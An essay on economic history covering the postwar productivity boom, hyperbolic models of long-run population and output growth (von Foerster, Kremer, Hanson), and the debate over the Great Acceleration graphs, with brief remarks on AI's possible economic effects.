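The economist Robert Gordon treats the postwar years as the later part of one large wave of productivity growth, from about 1920 to 1970, when the great inventions of the late nineteenth century spread through the economy. The economic historian Alexander Field places much of the advance earlier. He argues that American industry made great technical progress in the 1930s, obscured by the unemployment of the Depression, and that by the end of the war the country already had much of what it needed for the boom.

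The table partly supports both Field and Gordon. TFP grew faster in 1929–48 than in the decades before, with almost no new capital, which fits Field's account. Of the extra 1.1 points of growth in 1948–66, 0.7 came from investment and only 0.4 from TFP, which also fits Field, as one would expect this if firms were buying equipment they had put off because of the Depression and the war. But TFP growth was still highest after the war, which fits Gordon's long wave better. The figures combine the Depression and the war in one period, so they cannot show how much of the 1929–48 TFP gain came before 1941.

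In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (June 2026), the economist Paul Krugman calls the postwar productivity boom "notable because it wasn't driven by radical new technologies". This bears directly on AI because the postwar boom was the largest on record, which challenges the view that a boom needs a dramatic invention.

The usual explanation for the postwar boom is that electricity and the internal combustion engine were old by 1950 but still spreading. Taylor (2023), in *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT*, reported a newspaper column in which Krugman made much the same argument, crediting the boom of the 1940s to the 1970s to technologies such as the combustion engine that dated from decades before. Both sides agree that the important inventions came long before the boom, so they disagree less than it seems.

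The timing fits electricity less well, though. Crafts's 2012 survey puts its contribution to American productivity growth at 0.4 percentage points a year in 1899–1919 and almost a full point in the 1920s, so factories had already made large gains from it a generation before the boom. If electricity was still driving growth in the 1950s, it was probably doing so more through homes and newer industries. The internal combustion engine fits better, since cars, lorries and tractors were still remaking transport and farming. The argument is stronger still for Europe and Japan, which had yet to adopt much of the technology that was standard in American industry, but there it is the same as the catch-up explanation.

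### Why growth slowed after 1973

The best-supported explanation for the end of the boom in Europe and Japan is that they had little room left for catch-up growth. Reconstruction was over, fewer surplus workers remained on farms, and each new machine added less to output than the one before. Capital's typical contribution to annual productivity growth in Europe was about 1 percentage point lower in 1970–90 than in the 1960s, and that of total factor productivity (TFP) was 1.6 points lower.

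The bargains between workers and employers also broke down. Unions became more militant in the 1970s and capital could move abroad more easily, so both sides had less reason to be patient. Eichengreen adds that institutions suited to copying existing technology did not suit inventing new technology. Government spending on pensions and benefits also rose, from 10.5% of output in the median European country in 1960 to 21.1% in 1980. One study implies that the accompanying rise in direct taxes, about 10 percentage points of output between 1965 and 1995, could have cut growth by about a percentage point a year. Even so, Western Europe's output per hour kept catching up, reaching 85% of the American level by 1995. Its output per person stayed near 70% because Europeans worked less, through unemployment, earlier retirement and longer holidays.

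The end of catch-up growth does not explain why the United States, the leading economy, also slowed down. Its TFP growth fell from 1.9% a year in 1948–66 to 0.3% in 1966–89.

The 1973 oil shock, when the price of crude roughly quadrupled within months, is the obvious candidate for what ended the boom. It hit every rich country at about the same time, and other explanations have trouble accounting for why growth slowed in so many countries at once. The shock also helped to break down the wage bargains in Europe. It explains the long American slowdown less well, because oil prices collapsed in 1986 but American productivity growth did not revive until the mid-1990s.

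Gordon argues that the boom ended because the gains from the great inventions had been used up. A house can get running water only once, for example. An article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine calls electric lighting and running water low-hanging fruit, of which less is left (IMF 2025). Computers are the natural test of this view. Crafts reports that information technology added 1.45 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1995–2006, more than electricity did in the 1920s. Yet overall growth did not match the postwar boom, because the rest of the economy contributed less, and Krugman now says the computer boom petered out disappointingly early.

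A fourth account is that ideas have become harder to find. Each advance takes more researchers than the last, so a country has to keep expanding its research effort to keep growth steady. This explains a gradual slowdown in growth better than a sudden one, because it gives no reason for a sharp change around 1970. It is consistent with 150 years of steady American growth if the number of researchers rose fast enough to offset the growing difficulty.

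Measurement error may also explain part of the American slowdown. A commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded in 1996 that official figures overstated inflation, and so understated growth, by about 0.6 points a year. Adding that back would raise TFP growth for 1966–89 from 0.3% to 0.9%, still less than half the postwar rate.

### Could a new technology repeat the boom?

If reconstruction or surplus farm workers explain most of the postwar boom, it is a poor guide to what any technology can do. Rich countries have no wartime shortfall to make up and very few farmers left to move into other work. Poorer countries still have a gap with rich countries to close and farm workers to move, so a new technology could speed up their growth if it is profitable at their wages and their firms can absorb it. That would raise world output without raising productivity in the most advanced economies.

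The catch-up account leaves more room for another boom. If a technology pushed a few countries far ahead, it would reopen the gap, and the followers could have their own boom some years later. In Eichengreen's view, they would also need institutions that make the investment worthwhile, and such institutions can fail when conditions change, as they did in the 1970s.

In the United States, a frontier economy, raising productivity growth from the 1.8% a year of 1990–2003 to the 3.1% of 1948–66 would make output per hour about 29% higher after 20 years than it would otherwise be. That gain would be very large but far short of explosive growth. On Gordon's account, achieving it would take an invention as broad in its effects as electricity. If the problem is that ideas are harder to find, a technology would have to make research itself more productive, and its effect could then last longer than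 one wave of growth.

Field's account and the "still spreading" answer to Krugman both suggest a long delay between an invention and its largest effect on growth. Steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth about a century after James Watt's patent. Growth accounting explains much of the delay, because a new industry's effect on the whole economy depends on its size. An industry that makes up 1.4% of output, as the American computer and telecoms industry did in 1973–95, adds only 0.28 percentage points to national growth even if its productivity rises 20% a year. The larger gains come later, when other firms buy the equipment and reorganise around it.

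In Krugman (2026), *Talking With Azeem Azhar*, a conversation recorded in June 2026, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar compared AI to electrification. He cited the economic historian Paul David's finding that about half of American firms had electrified before productivity rose, which Azhar said happened 35 years after the first power station. He estimated that American spending on AI over the previous year was about $60 billion, in an economy of $32 trillion. Executives at about 30 finance firms in New York all planned to spend more on AI the next year, although none could yet point to even a 0.1% improvement in their business.

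## 1960 to 2000: from a forecast of infinite population to models of accelerating growth

In November 1960, ten years into the boom, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, predicted in *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were probably half joking, and titled the paper *Doomsday*, but economists later took the mathematics seriously. In their model, the postwar boom comes near the end of a curve thousands of years long, whereas explanations based on reconstruction and catch-up attribute it to events in the few decades before.

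Biologists usually assume that crowding slows the growth of an animal population, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population may cope better with its surroundings and grow faster. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and looked for the curve of this kind that fitted best. They found:

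N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The amount in brackets is the number of years until the formula gives an infinite population, at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%, although it had only three adjustable numbers. The engineers estimated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the figures of his day. They expected food supplies to keep up, so they predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

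### When the formula stopped working

People often say that the formula worked until about 1960 and then failed. The table compares the formula with population figures from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (DeLong 1998), whose figure for 2000 is a projection. The growth rates are averages for the five years before each date.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth in the formula, % a year | Actual growth, % a year |
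|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.08 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.29 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.27 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The world had 8% more people than the formula gave in 1960 and 14% more in 1975. In 1987 *Science* ran an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appears in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. The formula's figure overtook the real population in about 1994 or 1995. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms also puts the population ahead of the formula in 1994, but the historian Alan MacEachern, cited by UA.News in *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), dates the change to around 1993.

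The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.28% in 1963, according to the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2025). The formula gave only 1.55% for that year. Actual growth then slowed while the formula's growth kept rising, and the two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. Because the real population was ahead by then, the formula's population took another twenty years to catch up. The formula therefore fit the number of people for some thirty years after growth stopped accelerating.

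The formula of von Foerster and colleagues gives about 480 billion people for 1 July 2026. Statistics Times (2026) reports that the United Nations projected 8.3 billion for that day, growing 0.83% a year. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate by about half, and suggested measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The population is still growing because people live longer.

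### Why this kind of growth reaches infinity

UA.News describes the 1960 model as exponential, but it is hyperbolic, with a growth rate almost exactly proportional to the number of people.

Suppose a population of 1 billion grows 1% a year, and the growth rate is proportional to size, so that 2 billion people would grow 2% a year. With N in billions, the number of people added each year is 0.01 × N × N, or

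dN/dt = 0.01 × N²

The pattern is easier to see in 1/N than in N. By the chain rule, 1/N changes each year by −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −0.01 because the N² cancels. So 1/N starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 every year.

| Year | 1/N | Population, billions | Growth rate, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
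| 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

If 1/N falls along a straight line, it must reach zero, and N is then infinite. The time left until that doomsday is always one divided by the current growth rate, which is 100 years at 1% and 50 years at 2%. At the 1963 peak of 2.28% it was 44 years, which would have put doomsday in 2007, because population was growing even faster than the doomsday formula predicted.

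If a population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size raised to a positive power B, and the pattern never breaks, the population reaches infinity at a finite date, even if B is less than 1. The time left is 1/(B × growth rate). With B at 0.5, the growth rate doubles only when the population quadruples, and a population growing 1% a year reaches infinity in 200 years. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the forecasting research group AI Impacts found roughly this relationship in DeLong's estimates of world output, with B between 0.5 and 0.75.

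### Kremer's model: more people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had a loose argument about cooperation but no economic model. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. It starts from a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry, meaning that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Inventing the plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers will use it or a million. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, 200 million people produce twice as many inventions as 100 million, and all of them can use every invention. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people:

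growth of technology = g × p

Here p is population and g is research productivity per person. Better technology raises output, which Kremer writes as Y = A × p^α, where A is technology. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and α is less than 1. Dividing output by population gives output per person, A / p^(1−α).

Kremer takes the last step from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows when income is above some level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology then ends up supporting more people at the old income instead of making anyone richer. If α is two-thirds, income stays at its old level only if p grows in line with A³, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general:

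growth of population = g / (1 − α) × p

Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology improves twice as fast and the population growth rate doubles. The growth rate is therefore proportional to population, which gives the hyperbolic curve again.

Population goes to infinity in this simple version, but not in Kremer's full model, where it takes time to respond to better technology. Once technology improves quickly enough, births cannot keep up and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people choose smaller families, perhaps because parents' time becomes more valuable and children need more schooling. Population growth then peaks and falls, which is the demographic transition, so population never becomes infinite.

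What happens to technology after that depends on how much old ideas help with new ones. Kremer borrows a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

new technology each year = g × p^ψ × A^φ

If φ is 1, technology grows at a percentage rate that depends on the number of researchers, so progress speeds up as the population grows. If φ is less than 1, ideas get harder to find, and steady population growth produces only steady growth in technology. Kremer shows that φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5 fit both the long acceleration and the modern period, assuming that population grows 1% a year and total factor productivity 2%. The same equation can therefore produce accelerating growth while more output leads to more people, and steady growth once that link ends. Kremer adds that this may help explain why productivity slowed after the boom.

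### Kremer's million years of data

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population for 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Most of the estimates for the past 12,000 years come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. In this data, population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s.

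In a regression of population growth on population, each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate 0.52 percentage points higher per year. The line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The 1960 doomsday formula implies nearly the same slope, about 0.55 points per billion. Three other sets of historical population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

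The high percentage is less impressive because ten of the 37 periods begin in 1850 or later, and most of the large growth rates are among them. Growth over short periods is also noisier, so Kremer ran the regression again with more weight on the long ones. The slope barely changed, but the line now explained 62% of the variation. Kremer also asked whether someone could have noticed the relationship before the Industrial Revolution. In the unweighted regressions, it is statistically significant from 4000 BC until the Roman Empire began to decline. It loses significance again around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and for 1600–1650, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty killed millions. Kremer treats these disasters as bad luck that averages out over long periods.

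The other test compares the regions that rising seas separated when the ice melted around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If they all began with the same technology and population density, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by 1500, when Europeans had just reconnected the Americas with the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's calculated density |
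|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | set to match |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World had the most advanced technology, and the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, while Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance of all five regions falling in this order at random is 1 in 120.

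Five places are a small sample, though, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the order alone does not prove that the number of inventors mattered. The model's densities fit less well than its ordering. Population in the Americas was more than six times as dense as the model predicts, and matching the Old World's density takes a slope of 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people, more than six times the slope in the regressions. At that slope, the Old World's population of 407 million would have been growing 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite by about 1573. World population actually grew about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. Kremer can bring the slope down to 0.85 by assuming 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million and treating the world as a single region, but the second assumption gives up the comparison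 between isolated regions.

### DeLong's estimates of world output

Kremer's test covered only population. DeLong extended it to output by multiplying Kremer's population figures by estimates of output per person, which came from Maddison for 1820 onwards. For earlier years, DeLong estimated output per person from the rate of population growth. In Maddison's figures, output per person between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War was about $1,165 higher, in 1990 prices, for each extra percentage point of population growth, and DeLong assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times.

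DeLong also thought that the usual figures miss the value of new kinds of goods. About three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, so DeLong multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four. DeLong admitted that this number was somewhat arbitrary, and published the series with and without the adjustment, but preferred the adjusted version.

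| Year | World output, $ billion (1990 prices) | With DeLong's adjustment for new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 18.5 |
| 1500 | 218 | 59 |
| 1800 | 650 | 175 |
| 1900 | 2,052 | 1,103 |
| 1950 | 5,379 | 4,082 |
| 2000 (projected) | 38,282 | 41,017 |

DeLong's output figures before 1820 are therefore derived from population figures. They cannot provide independent evidence that output accelerated, because a period of fast population growth automatically appears in them as a period of higher income. The different population estimates are not fully independent either. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, Maddison's figures before 1500 also draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones. DeLong noted that agreement among the estimates does not make them correct.

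### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson was the first to model output over such a long period, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times up to 2000) uses DeLong's preferred series with newer population estimates for the Stone Age. It treats history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which Hanson calls growth modes, each much faster than the one before.

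A new growth mode can begin as a tiny part of the economy. If one-thousandth of the economy doubled every 15 years while the rest doubled every 860 years, hardly anyone would notice for a century. After about 150 years, or ten doublings, the fast part would be nearly as large as everything else, and from then on the whole economy would grow at close to the fast part's rate. Hanson's simpler model adds up four exponential curves in this way. Another version has three curves but allows modes to help or replace each other, which makes some transitions gradual and others sudden.

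| Growth mode | Doubling time, four curves | Doubling time, three curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| No clear name, largest from 1730 | 58 years | (none) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the three-curve version, farming replaces hunting quickly, around 4900 BC, because the two compete for the same land and labour. The transition to industry is slow and reaches its midpoint only in 2020, because industry and farming help each other: better farming frees workers for factories, and factories make better farm tools.

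The postwar boom's doubling time of 14.5 years fits the four-curve model almost exactly, so in this model the boom was the normal speed of an industrial economy. But growth has been slower since, and the boom now looks more like the exception. Hanson's 15-year doubling time also comes partly from DeLong's adjustment for new goods. Between 1950 and 2000, output doubled every 15 years in the adjusted series, but took nearly 18 years to double in the unadjusted one.

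Hanson preferred the three-curve model, which treats the boom as a stage on the way to growth of 11.6% a year, or a doubling every 6.3 years. The model puts the midpoint of this transition at 2020, when growth would be the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.7%. Growth would then keep rising slowly. Actual growth is still only about 3%. Hanson had warned that the model's dates were less reliable than its growth rates. When fitted only to data up to 1900, it put the midpoint at about 2060 but still gave a doubling time of 6.4 years.

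Hanson used the same cut-off to check the four-curve model. When fitted to data up to 1900, the model forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, remarkably close to the 37-fold growth in DeLong's preferred series. Output grew only 19-fold over the century in the unadjusted series, so testing the model against that series would require a new fit.

### What the pattern implied for the next mode

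In the three-curve model, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 when farming replaced hunting and about 140 when industry replaced farming. Hanson also compares the hunting economy with the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared, roughly 150 times slower than that economy grew. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these three factors gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow several million-fold in a year.

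The four-curve model gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from about three weeks to four years, because the unnamed mode between farming and industry makes two of the jumps much smaller. A doubling time of four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive growth by Davidson's definition. Depending on which model Hanson chooses, the same history therefore implies an economy that grows a few times faster than today's or one that doubles within a month.

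The date when the industrial mode will end is just as uncertain. Hanson assumed that the mode would last until the economy had grown as much as it did in some earlier mode. In the four-curve model, this gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. In the three-curve model, it gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two dates had passed before Hanson finished revising the paper.

Hanson knew that these numbers sounded too fantastic to take seriously, but replied that a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. The abstract of the final version calls the evidence for a doubling time of days weak. That evidence is bound to be weak, because it comes from only two economic transitions and one based on animal brains. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any regular pattern,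 but still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Kremer objected to models with sharp breaks because they treat most of history as stagnation, even though that period produced the wheel, the plough and Euclid's geometry. Hanson's modes avoid this objection because the farming economy grows slowly throughout. In Kremer's model, growth should have sped up within the farming era because population kept rising, while in Hanson's the growth rate should have stayed about the same.

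In Kremer's figures, population grew about 0.08% a year between 4000 BC and the year 1, and about 0.06% a year between the year 1 and 1500. The average population was almost six times larger in the later period, so Kremer's rule implies that growth should have been almost six times as fast, but it was slower. The growth rate in Hanson's farming mode, 0.076% a year, is close to both.

But that result depends on how many people were alive in 4000 BC. McEvedy and Jones estimated 7 million, and the ecologist Edward Deevey estimated 86.5 million. With Deevey's estimate, population grew only 0.011% a year until the year 1 and 0.084% a year from the year 1 to 1650, so growth accelerated as Kremer's model requires.

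The smooth model does better after 1500, because population growth rose steadily rather than jumping. It averaged about 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1750, 0.5% over the next century, 0.9% in 1900–1950 and 1.9% in 1950–70. Hanson can match this rise only with an extra mode or a very slow transition, which gives each version of his model eight adjustable numbers. The single hyperbola that Hanson fitted to the same output data has only three, so its larger average error, 10% against less than 2% for the modes, is to be expected.

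That hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, earlier than the doomsday of the 1960 paper. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted population, output and stock-market indices and estimated a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. AI Impacts found that the trend in output data from 1300 to 1950 reached infinity in the later twentieth century, and that growth had since fallen far behind it. These dates vary too widely to be good forecasts, even if growth accelerated for most of history. Researchers returned to the question with better statistical tests between 2019 and 2022.

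The models also differ on what could make growth speed up again. In Kremer's model, growth stopped accelerating because richer people have fewer children, so extra output no longer produces extra inventors. Restarting the feedback would require some other way of turning output into ideas. In Hanson's model, a new mode may become possible once the economy reaches a certain size or some key technology becomes cheap enough. His leading candidate was computers that could do most human work, which some forecasters in the 1990s expected by the mid-2020s.

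## 2000 to 2026: how the Great Acceleration was named, measured and disputed

In 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that the Earth had left the Holocene, the geological epoch that began about 11,700 years ago, and entered a new one shaped by people, the Anthropocene. He placed its start in the late eighteenth century, around the time of James Watt's steam engine. The International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, where Crutzen was a vice-chair, set out to chart how human impact on the Earth had grown since then. Its scientists drew 24 graphs covering 1750 to 2000, 12 of human activity and 12 of the state of the Earth, and published them in a 2004 book, *Global Change and the Earth System*.

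Earth-system scientists expected a steady climb from the Industrial Revolution onwards, but most of the curves crept upwards for a century and a half and then rose steeply from about 1950. Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues (2015) write in *The trajectory of the Anthropocene* that this surprised Earth-system scientists but was already well known to historians. John McNeill had described it in *Something New Under the Sun* (2000), an environmental history of the twentieth century. In the early 1990s the historian Christian Pfister had called the European part of it "the 1950s syndrome".

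The Great Acceleration got its name in June 2005, a year after the graphs appeared. Steffen was chairing a working group of natural scientists, social scientists and humanities scholars at a Dahlem workshop, one of a series of research meetings in Berlin. Head, Steffen and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Great Acceleration is real and provides a quantitative basis* that the discussion reminded McNeill of Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), which described how production, social behaviour, politics and law had changed together in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The economy and the natural world seemed to have changed together in the same way after 1950, so McNeill suggested "the Great Acceleration" in homage. The name first appeared in print in 2007, in the workshop's proceedings and in a journal article, *The Anthropocene*.

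McNeill later wrote a history of the period with Peter Engelke, *The Great Acceleration* (2016). Economists attribute the boom to reconstruction and catch-up, while McNeill and Engelke put cheap fossil energy near the centre of the story. They also discuss at length the Cold War, when governments built weapons plants and dams with little regard for the damage. They expected the acceleration to be brief because the world has a limited number of rivers to dam and a limited supply of oil, forest and fish.

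### The 24 graphs

Steffen and colleagues extended the graphs to 2010 and replaced four of them. Energy use replaced the number of McDonald's restaurants, which had stood for globalisation. Ocean acidity replaced great floods, the tonnage of fish caught replaced the share of fisheries at their limit, and the abundance of wild species replaced modelled extinctions.

| Human activity | Source | Type of figure |
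|---|---|---|
| Population | HYDE, a historical database | Model before 1950 |
| Real GDP | Maddison, joined to US government figures | Historians' estimates, then statistics |
| Foreign direct investment | IMF and the UN trade body | Statistics from 1948 |
| Urban population | HYDE | Model before 1950 |
| Energy use | Arnulf Grubler and colleagues | Estimates from 1850, scaled from population before that |
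| Fertiliser use | Fertiliser industry association | Statistics |
| Large dams | International dam register | Count |
| Water use | WaterGAP model | Model, from 1900 |
| Paper production | UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Statistics from 1961 |
| New motor vehicles | International Road Federation | Statistics from 1963 |
| Telephones | A World Bank dataset and the UN | Statistics from 1950 |
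| International tourist arrivals | UN tourism body | Statistics from 1950 |

| State of the Earth | Source | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and methane in the air (three graphs) | Antarctic ice and an Australian air-monitoring station | Measurement |
| Ozone loss over Antarctica | British Antarctic Survey | Measurement from 1956 |
| Surface temperature | UK climate record | Measurement from 1850 |
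| Ocean acidity | Climate models | Model, with a high-emissions scenario after 2005 |
| Marine fish catch | FAO | Statistics from 1950 |
| Farmed shrimp | FAO | Statistics, postwar only |
| Nitrogen reaching coasts | A 2002 study | Model |
| Tropical forest lost since 1700 | Land-use reconstructions | Model |
| Farmland as a share of land | Land-use reconstructions | Model |
| Decline in wild species on land | GLOBIO3 model | Model |

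Many of the 24 curves provide limited evidence about whether growth sped up around 1950. Eight begin between 1948 and 1963, too late to show a change. Six others come from models, and the two population series rely on a model for the years before 1950. The remaining eight cover output, energy, fertiliser, dams, the three greenhouse gases and temperature. Temperature did not begin its fastest rise until about 1970. Head and colleagues think that smoke from postwar industry reflected enough sunlight to offset some of the warming until clean-air rules took effect, and that natural shifts in ocean heat may have added to the delay.

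Some of the modelled curves also share inputs. The reconstructions of farmland and forest draw partly on HYDE, and the species model starts from HYDE's land-use estimates, so these curves would tend to rise together even if the estimates were wrong. DeLong's early output figures have the same weakness because he derived them from population. The world certainly had far fewer telephones and tourists in 1930 than in 1990, but a curve that starts in 1950 can only show that the level is now high. Testing the claim that many things sped up at the same moment requires earlier figures.

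The claim has become more modest. The 2004 book described "sharp changes in the slope of the curves" around the 1950s in every case, but in 2015 Steffen and colleagues wrote that a sharp mid-century acceleration is not so clear in all of the Earth-system graphs.

### Curves that had begun to flatten

Several curves had started to level off by 2010, for different reasons. The ozone hole has been roughly stable since about 1990 because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to control the chemicals that cause it. The marine fish catch has stagnated since the late 1980s because fleets were running out of fish, and fish farming has made up the difference. Dam building slowed because the world has a limited number of large rivers. Methane levelled off in the late 1990s and rose again from 2007, and scientists still debate why.

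The spread of farmland began to slow in about 1950, just when most of the other curves turned upwards, mainly because farmers were getting more food from the same land. Telephones took off only in about 1990, with the mobile phone. The graphs do not all turn at the same time, although most of the large economic ones rise steeply after the war.

### The updates of 2024 to 2026

The 2015 graphs remained the standard version for a decade. PBScience reprinted them without new data in its *Planetary Health Check Report 2024*, the first of an annual series on nine environmental limits known as planetary boundaries. The caption describes the trends as shifting in the 1950s from "gradual, linear trends to rapid, exponential ones". This is wrong for population and output, which were already growing faster than exponentially before 1950.

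A year later, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Supplementary Materials for the Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) listed newer data, with series running as far as 2024. It replaces modelled data with FAO statistics for farmland from 1961 and with satellite images for tropical forest from 1993. It drops motor vehicles and tourism, and adds international infrastructure agreements and the number of transistors on a microprocessor. The transistor series starts at 1 in 1947, for the first transistor, so its steep rise is not evidence that anything sped up after the war.

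*Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026) finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth* ("Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends"). The 2024 edition counted six.

Globaïa, which makes scientific visualisations and drew the graphs for the 2024 edition, has published an interactive version that runs to 2025 where data are available. The interactive version ends the nitrogen and wild-species curves in 2000 because the next values in those sources are scenarios for 2035 and 2050. The species series has only six points, 50 years apart, so a line joining them can change direction in 1950 but not in 1930 or 1970.

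Readers can switch each panel from the level to the yearly increase, in units such as tonnes, or to a logarithmic scale. The main dispute about the data centres on which of these views to use.

### Nielsen's objection

Ron Nielsen, a retired nuclear physicist in Australia, argues that there was no Great Acceleration. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (Nielsen, 2018) analysed percentage growth rates in 23 series, most of them from the 2015 dataset, and found no abrupt rise in growth around 1950. In most series the rate fell in the second half of the twentieth century, which Nielsen calls "the Great Deceleration".

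Nielsen also argues that population and output roughly followed hyperbolas for most of the past 2,000 years. A hyperbola has no point where fast growth suddenly begins, so on this view the 1950s were the steep end of an old curve, and output has been dropping below that curve ever since.

Readers can check this against Maddison's growth rates. Nielsen's curves reach infinity in about 1979 for output and 2044 for population, and those dates fix the growth rate for every earlier year, as in the 1960 doomsday formula.

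| Period | Population on Nielsen's curve, % a year | Actual | Output on Nielsen's curve, % a year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1973 | 1.2 | 1.9 | about 7 | 4.9 |

As Nielsen says, the boom in output was slower than the curve requires. But output also grew almost twice as fast as the curve requires between 1870 and 1913, so the shortfall in the 1950s means less than it seems to. Population growth, at least, did change around 1950. Population matches Nielsen's curve closely until then and grows much faster afterwards. Nielsen calls this a minor and temporary boost, but by 1973 it amounted to more than half a billion extra people.

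Nielsen (2023), in *Towards a better understanding of the Anthropocene*, found falling growth rates in a further set of series, including air transport, meat production and carbon dioxide emissions. In one series, the amount of rock and soil that people move by mining, building and dredging, the growth rate instead rose until about 1950 and then fell, which is close to what the name "Great Acceleration" suggests.

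Nielsen also projects that energy from fossil fuels will peak in about 2040 and meat production in about 2070. These dates deserve little weight because Nielsen fits a falling straight line to each growth rate and extends it. Any such line eventually reaches zero, so the method produces a peak whether or not one is coming.

### The reply from Head, Steffen and others

Head and colleagues concede that "rapid increase" would describe the change better than "acceleration", which the group in Berlin meant as a metaphor, but they say the name is now too well established to replace. They still consider it misleading to call the period a deceleration when most of the quantities that change the atmosphere and the oceans have kept rising. They also think it unimportant whether the high growth of the 1950s arrived suddenly or built up over centuries.

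Their other argument is that nobody expected rapid growth to last. The 2004 book included a sketch of three possible futures, in which the rising curve levels off, collapses or does something in between. Head and colleagues describe the gentler two as logistic curves, which have a flattened S shape, and write that the growth rate peaks at the midpoint of the S. That is true of the yearly increase but not of the percentage rate. Take a quantity with a ceiling of 100 whose growth starts at nearly 5% a year:

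| Level | Growth, % a year | Yearly increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The yearly increase rises until the halfway point, while the percentage growth rate falls from the start. Head and colleagues can therefore call the first half of this curve an acceleration, and Nielsen can call all of it a deceleration, without either making an arithmetic error.

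### Cement as a level and as a growth rate

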